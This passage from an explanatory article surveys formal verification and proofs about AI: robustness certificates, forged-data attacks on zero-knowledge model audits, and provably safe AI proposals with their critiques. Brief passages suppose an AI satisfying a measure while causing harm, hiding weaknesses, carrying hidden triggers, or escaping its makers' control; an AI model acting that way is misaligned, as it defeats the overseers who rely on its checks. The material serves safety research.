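- They found the *loop invariants*, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a step. A proof about a loop usually needs one, and the AI provers did not find them.
- They guided the harder algebra, such as the proof that one function computes exactly the value in a published mathematical definition.
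- They rewrote code that the translation tools could not handle. The proof then covers the rewritten version, and users have to trust that it behaves like the original.

The method also works only for "safe" Rust, the part of the language where the compiler already prevents most memory errors. For a while, the researchers could not combine their tools because each required a different version of Lean.

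AI provers have improved since then, as Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries showed in October. Writing specifications will probably remain the hardest part to hand over to AI, because someone has to decide what the program should do. The researchers also relied on Lean's kernel to catch the AI's mistakes, two months before the kernel accepted the false Collatz proof.

Proofs could still help with Holley's worry about programs that nobody understands. A reviewer who trusts the proof needs to understand only the specification, which can be much shorter than the code.

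### Memory-safe hardware

Another approach is to leave flaws in place but make them harmless. C programs refer to data in memory with *pointers*. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is an address, with no record of where the data ends. If a program sets aside 100 bytes for a message and an attacker sends 300, the program may write the other 200 over whatever comes next. On a processor with CHERI, each pointer also includes the limits of the memory it may reach. Programs can't forge or widen these limits, and the processor stops the program when it tries to write byte 101.

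*CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes how a Cambridge researcher tested this on a flaw that Claude had found. The kernel of FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, had an error of this kind that let an attacker take control of the machine over the network without logging in. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, contains the same faulty code, but when the researcher carried out the first step of the attack, the processor stopped the write before it did any damage.

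The kernel then shut down, so an attacker could still crash the server, perhaps repeatedly. Davis, who works on CHERI, considers an unexpected restart far better than losing control of the machine. He hopes future versions can stop only the affected part.

Anthropic's November list gives a rough idea of how many flaws this would affect. Of its 95 public entries in the CVE catalogue, the standard register of software flaws, 50 involve reading or writing outside the intended memory. CHERI's limits should catch these errors, although the flaws Anthropic has published so far may not be typical. Another 15 involve memory that the program has freed, as Bad Epoll does. Limits alone do not stop these, because an old pointer can stay within its limits after the memory is reused for something else. The system also needs a way to cancel old pointers.

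CHERI requires a new processor, so it can't protect the routers and phones that people already own. It also doesn't prevent mistakes in code that uses memory correctly. wolfSSL's missing tag check and OpenVM's missing test on $u$ would cause the same harm on a CHERI processor.

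## Proofs about AI: robustness certificates and provably safe systems

Engineers could prove that wolfSSL checks every authentication tag because somebody had written down what the check should do, but no such specification exists for an image classifier. A *neural network* turns an image into an answer by multiplying and adding millions of learned numbers, and its developers judge it by how often its answers match the labels people gave to test images. To prove anything about it, a researcher needs a property that can be written as a formula without defining what a cat looks like.

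The property researchers have studied most is stability, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the answer. Some have since proposed going much further and proving that AI systems cannot cause certain kinds of harm.

### Adversarial examples

An attacker can usually alter a photograph that a network classifies correctly, in a way too small for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered photograph an *adversarial example*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program can find such a change with little computation, but random noise of the same size rarely changes the network's answer. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal the problem.

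The usual defence against adversarial examples is to find them during training and teach the network the right answers. This makes the network harder to fool, but its developers can say only which attacks have failed so far. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

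A *robustness certificate* is a proof that a network's answer does not change within a stated distance of one input. Checking exactly whether the answer can change is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers mostly use faster methods that sometimes fail to certify an input even though the answer is stable.

### Voting on noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* works with any classifier. Instead of classifying an image once, a program does the following:

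1. It makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. It runs the original network on each copy.
3. It gives the most common answer.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every image closer to the original than

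$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about $-1.28$. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, then $R=0.25\times2.56=0.64$.

The proof works from the worst network that could have produced the same vote. Suppose the network can answer only "cat" or "dog", and it answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud of copies in some direction. In the worst case, all the "dog" copies lie at the far end of the cloud in that direction, beyond a straight boundary. For 10% of a bell curve to lie beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of $1.28\times0.5=0.64$. The cloud has to move that far before half of it is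 across the boundary and "dog" can win.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger distance using only the vote.

To measure the distance between two images, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker can spread a distance of 0.64 over them in different ways:

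| Number of values changed | Change to each, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 163 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 26,700 (about 18% of them) | 1 |
| All 150,528 | 0.42 |

A change spread evenly over the whole image is therefore less than half of one brightness level per value. For this guarantee, the network must recognise images under far stronger noise, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels, and the noise makes it less accurate. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, the 2019 classifier with the least noise was right 67% of the time, and its answer was both right and certified within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images. With four times as much noise, the classifier was right 44% of the time, and certified within a distance of 3.0 for 12% of images.

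Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all come out as "cat", the program can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9931, with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.23 when $\sigma=0.5$. If 100,000 copies all come out as "cat", the distance rises to 1.91. Each certificate requires many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

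### Networks that cannot overreact

Another approach is to build a network that cannot react sharply to anything. A classifier gives a score to each possible answer and picks the highest. Suppose that changing the input by a distance $d$ can never change the scores by more than $L\times d$. The number $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant* of the network. If the two highest scores are $F_1$ and $F_2$, the answer cannot change within a distance of

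$$\frac{F_1-F_2}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The $\sqrt2$ accounts for a change that lowers one score while raising the other. With $L=1$ and scores of 3.2 for "cat" and 2.1 for "dog", the distance is 0.78. Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network and no sampling.

The difficulty is keeping $L$ small. A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on $L$ for the whole network. If each of ten layers can double a change, the limit is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and the certificates are too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues explain that designers usually build every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change, then train the network to leave large gaps between its scores.

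*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach up to networks with a billion learned numbers and improved on earlier methods in nearly every comparison. The exception was on CIFAR-10, a test with small images in ten categories, where a 2022 network still had the best certified score for changes of up to about two brightness levels per value. That network classified about 71.6% of images correctly and certified 49.0%. Scores are much lower on harder tests. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, a 2025 network called BRONet classified 41.2% of images correctly and certified 12.1% at the largest distance tested. LipNeXt did better on both measures.

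*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a much larger improvement, certifying 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance where an earlier smoothing method certified 29.2%. It measures distance by adding up the changes without squaring them, so its figures can't be compared with LipNeXt's. The method also replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation.

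### What a certificate leaves unproved

A robustness certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same under small changes to the input, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network confidently labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, a certificate for that answer guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore combines a theorem about stability with an ordinary test against human labels, which exist only for the test images.

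Distance is also a poor measure of which changes matter. If a photographer takes a picture of a dog, steps to the left and takes another, almost every value in the picture changes, so the second picture is far outside any certified distance of the first even though it shows the same dog. The problem is harder for text. An assistant should act differently if "pay this invoice" becomes "do not pay this invoice", which is a tiny edit, but it should ignore a paragraph of hidden instructions added to an email, which is a large one. It is hard to see what distance would separate the edits a language model should ignore from those it should notice.

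Learned behaviour is hard to prove correct because it has no specification. The ML-KEM standard defines the right output for every input, so a proof can cover every input. For recognising dogs or answering email sensibly, people have only examples. Developers train networks for such tasks largely because nobody could write the rule.

### Passing an audit with forged data

An auditor who measures only how often a model is right doesn't need a rule. Companies often want to keep their models secret, so cryptographers have designed audits that use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company commits to its model, as the prover commits to secret inputs in Fiat–Shamir, and then proves that the committed model reaches a certain accuracy on the auditor's data. Later it can prove to each customer that an answer came from the same model.

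*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed how a company could cheat in such an audit without breaking any of the cryptography. The paper's example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. If the insurer sees the audit data before it commits to a model, it can train the model on every audit claim with the correct decision, along with slightly different versions of each claim that are all marked "deny".

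Suppose the audit data contains a claim for $2,000 from a 40-year-old, which the insurer should approve. The insurer adds claims for $2,000 from people aged 39 and 41, and claims for $1,999 and $2,001 from people aged 40, all marked "deny". It then trains a *decision tree*, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, in the normal way. Luck and colleagues proved that the tree denies every claim except those almost identical to an approved claim in the audit. A proof that the insurer trained its model correctly would not expose this, because the training itself was done correctly.

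In one experiment, a model had over 99% accuracy in the audit and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The researchers also trained models that treated men and women almost equally in a fairness audit and about as unequally as possible afterwards. Adding extra copies of the audit data to the training data made the two datasets look alike to standard statistical tests. Six of the nine published audit schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme did not specify when the company sees the audit data, or allowed a public dataset.

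The proofs in those schemes are correct, but they only establish accuracy on one dataset, while the auditor wants to know about accuracy for future customers. Luck and colleagues fix this by having the company commit to its model before the auditor draws a fresh random sample. The sample serves the same purpose as the random challenge in Fiat–Shamir, and either is useless if the prover can predict it.

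Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most $t$, and passes any model whose error rate on $n$ samples is at most $t+\delta$. If a model's true error rate is above $t+2\delta$, the probability that it passes is at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 samples and $\delta=0.02$, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants at most 5% errors would therefore pass models with up to 7% errors in the sample and could be confident that the true error rate is no higher than 9%. Each audit needs new data because the company has seen the old sample.

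This guarantee is useful for insurance claims, as long as future claims resemble the sample. It is much less useful for an agent that reads email, because an attacker can write the one message in a thousand that the agent gets wrong.

### Proofs that harm is impossible

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who works on AI safety, seek guarantees that hold even against an attacker far more intelligent than any person. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that harm should be impossible "according to the laws of physics".

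They do not expect to prove much about large neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy. Their plan is to use networks to discover how to do a task, then replace them with ordinary programs:

1. People write a specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Computer scientists call the combination *proof-carrying code*.
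3. A small checker verifies the proof. Secure hardware refuses to run any program that lacks a valid one.

Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker written in 300 lines of Python. A small checker matters more now than in 2023, because AI models have since become good at exploiting bugs in Lean's much larger kernel.

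Protected machines would form several layers of defence. Someone who wanted to release an engineered virus would need an AI to design it, processors to run the AI, a machine to make the DNA and perhaps drones to spread the virus. Under the plan, each of these would require a proof of safety before it did anything.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

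If an exactly described finite machine is safe, its safety can in principle be proved by checking every possible state. But even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system can be safe without a proof that people can use. A proof also applies only to the description of the machine, which can leave something out, as seL4's left out timing.

They also suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Erlang's SSH server, which ran commands before login, would have failed this test. Binance's servers might have passed it, because the thieves used a genuine deployment token.

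### A self-driving car in three parts

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a broader family of proposals. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, partly because someone could hide a trigger in a network, and testers would have no practical way to find it. They want three things in its place: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

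One of their examples is a self-driving car. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay defending the approach, suggests basing the specification on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for driving without causing accidents. A simplified version of one rule, with illustrative numbers, shows how the parts fit together:

- **World model.** Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. The car in front can lose at most 8 metres per second of speed each second. The car behind starts braking within half a second and then loses at least 6.
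- **Safety specification.** The car behind never hits the car in front.
- **Verifier.** It proves that the specification holds if the gap is larger than the distance the rear car covers while reacting and braking, minus the distance the front car covers while braking:

$$30\times0.5+\frac{30^2}{2\times6}-\frac{30^2}{2\times8}=15+75-56.25=33.75\text{ metres}$$

A neural network can still drive, but a small verified program checks each of its commands and brakes instead if the command would make the gap ahead too short. As in CaMeL, ordinary software limits what the model can do, so nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights. In the essay's design, this program would run on a verified kernel, which adds physical assumptions like seL4's.

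The guarantee depends on the numbers in the world model. If worn brakes slow the car by only 5 metres per second each second, it needs a gap of 48.75 metres, and the proof for a gap of 33.75 metres no longer applies. The car also has to measure the gap correctly, and heavy snow could blind its camera and radar at the same time.

Dalrymple and colleagues would have the car check these assumptions as it drives and switch to a simple backup controller if one fails. They would also include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

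$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but 37% if it is one in a thousand. Finding $\varepsilon$ still requires observation.

The specification is also weaker than a passenger might assume. The driving rules ensure only that the car does not cause a crash if other people obey the law. The essay's justification is that no rule can stop a malicious driver from ramming the car.

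### Can anyone model the world?

Critics object that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has an adequate symbolic description of most of the world. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, seems to require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

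Defenders reply that a safe DNA synthesiser doesn't need a model of the body. A board of biologists could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This answers the objection for that machine, although the biologists could still put something dangerous on the list. But one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that checks whether the risk from any given sequence is below a stated limit. That AI would need a model of how molecules cause disease, so the objection does apply to a system that has been proposed.

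Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This seems right. They argue further that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a model good enough for an attacker's one plan may not be accurate enough for a proof that has to cover every plan.

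Imperfect models can still be very useful in engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But bridge designers want their bridges to stay up. An AI that wanted a bridge to fall could perhaps follow every rule in the engineering manual and still leave a fatal weakness, much as the insurer followed every rule of the audit.

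### Can anyone specify harm?

A rule against false statements would not be enough to stop a chatbot from spreading misinformation, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify in general. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure while causing the harm that the measure was meant to prevent.

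Tegmark and Omohundro answer that work on provable safety can proceed without a definition of harm, because precise rules about access to computers would already prevent a lot of harm. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests copying the law where it is clear and refusing anything doubtful. An AI might then reject many harmless requests about biology to avoid helping with a weapon. AI could also help people write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two drafts conflict.

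Sometimes the rule a system must obey is much simpler than the skill it needs. A program that plays chess well is complicated, but the rules of chess are short, so someone can prove that the program makes only legal moves without understanding how it chooses them. The defenders' replies are stronger for tasks like this, and for machines with one job, than for a general assistant, which can be asked about anything. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A proof at a lower level can be valuable, but "safe" then means only that the system obeys the rules someone managed to write.

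### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser's design doesn't show that the machine in the laboratory matches that design. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a chip that researchers designed with a hidden component, which slowly charges up when a program repeats a rare instruction and eventually opens a back door. An inspector would have great difficulty finding the component.

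Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling the manufacturing, fitting sensors that erase secret keys when they detect tampering, and having networks of devices check one another. These measures would make attacks harder, but a proof about a sensor still assumes that the designer has thought of the ways to attack it. Their paper lists provable hardware and tamper detection among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

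With the commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Luck and colleagues describe, a company can show that an answer came from the model it committed to. Critics therefore go too far when they also say that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot know whether a proof about a model applies to the one that answers. These methods would identify the model, but they would not show that the answer was safe.

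### Limits from logic, and the cost of one failure

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a safe and trusted system must sometimes decline a question that a person could answer. Here, "safe" means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know", and "trusted" means that people assume it is safe. In a simplified version of the proof, the system always responds when asked whether a program eventually stops. Someone gives it a program that asks the system whether that same program stops. If the system says "it stops", the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once.

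A safe system cannot answer "it stops", because the program would then run forever and the answer would be wrong. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore work out that the program does stop, even though the system can never give that answer.

This program is as contrived as the server that Canetti and colleagues used against random oracles, and the result only slightly weakens the proposals. A program that limits a car or a DNA synthesiser can block anything it cannot prove safe, and such cases will rarely arise by accident.

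Other doubts are about the real world. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people may be unable to control advanced AI, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel suspects that a provably safe design for general AI would need an infeasible amount of computing, and adds that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Physical problems such as worn brakes and badly placed sensors seem more urgent than possible changes to the theories.

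Yampolskiy has also argued that ordinary security can tolerate some failures, while the safety of a very advanced AI might not. A bank can refund a stolen payment and issue a new card. If an AI more capable than its makers escaped their control, they might not be able to correct the mistake.

This is a good reason to want a proof before anyone runs such a system, but it also makes the proof harder to rely on. Cryptographers have often discovered a missing assumption only after an attack, as they did with SSH. They could repair SSH and try again, but Yampolskiy assumes that the first proof has to be about the right thing.

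### Results by late 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast about theorem proving has held up well. In 2023 they expected AI to transform formal verification, which then took what they called "gargantuan effort" for a system like seL4. AI agents have since written and verified software such as lean-zip on their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to turn networks into verified programs has been demonstrated on a much smaller problem. In his talk, Tegmark described training a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool then extracted the network's method as a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. They could state that theorem because people already knew the rule for addition, but nobody could state an equivalent theorem for a network that recognises dogs. Tegmark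 and Omohundro concede that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can write out everything it has learned as code, which could be too late for their purpose.

For AI agents in use today, the most practical results are proofs about the software around a model, such as the one for LLMbda. Engineers have also built formal world models for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems, where they know or can control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples, such as a medical adviser with a model of the human body, were still plans in 2024. Better theorem provers make the verifier easier to build, but they do not supply a model of the body or a definition of good medical advice.
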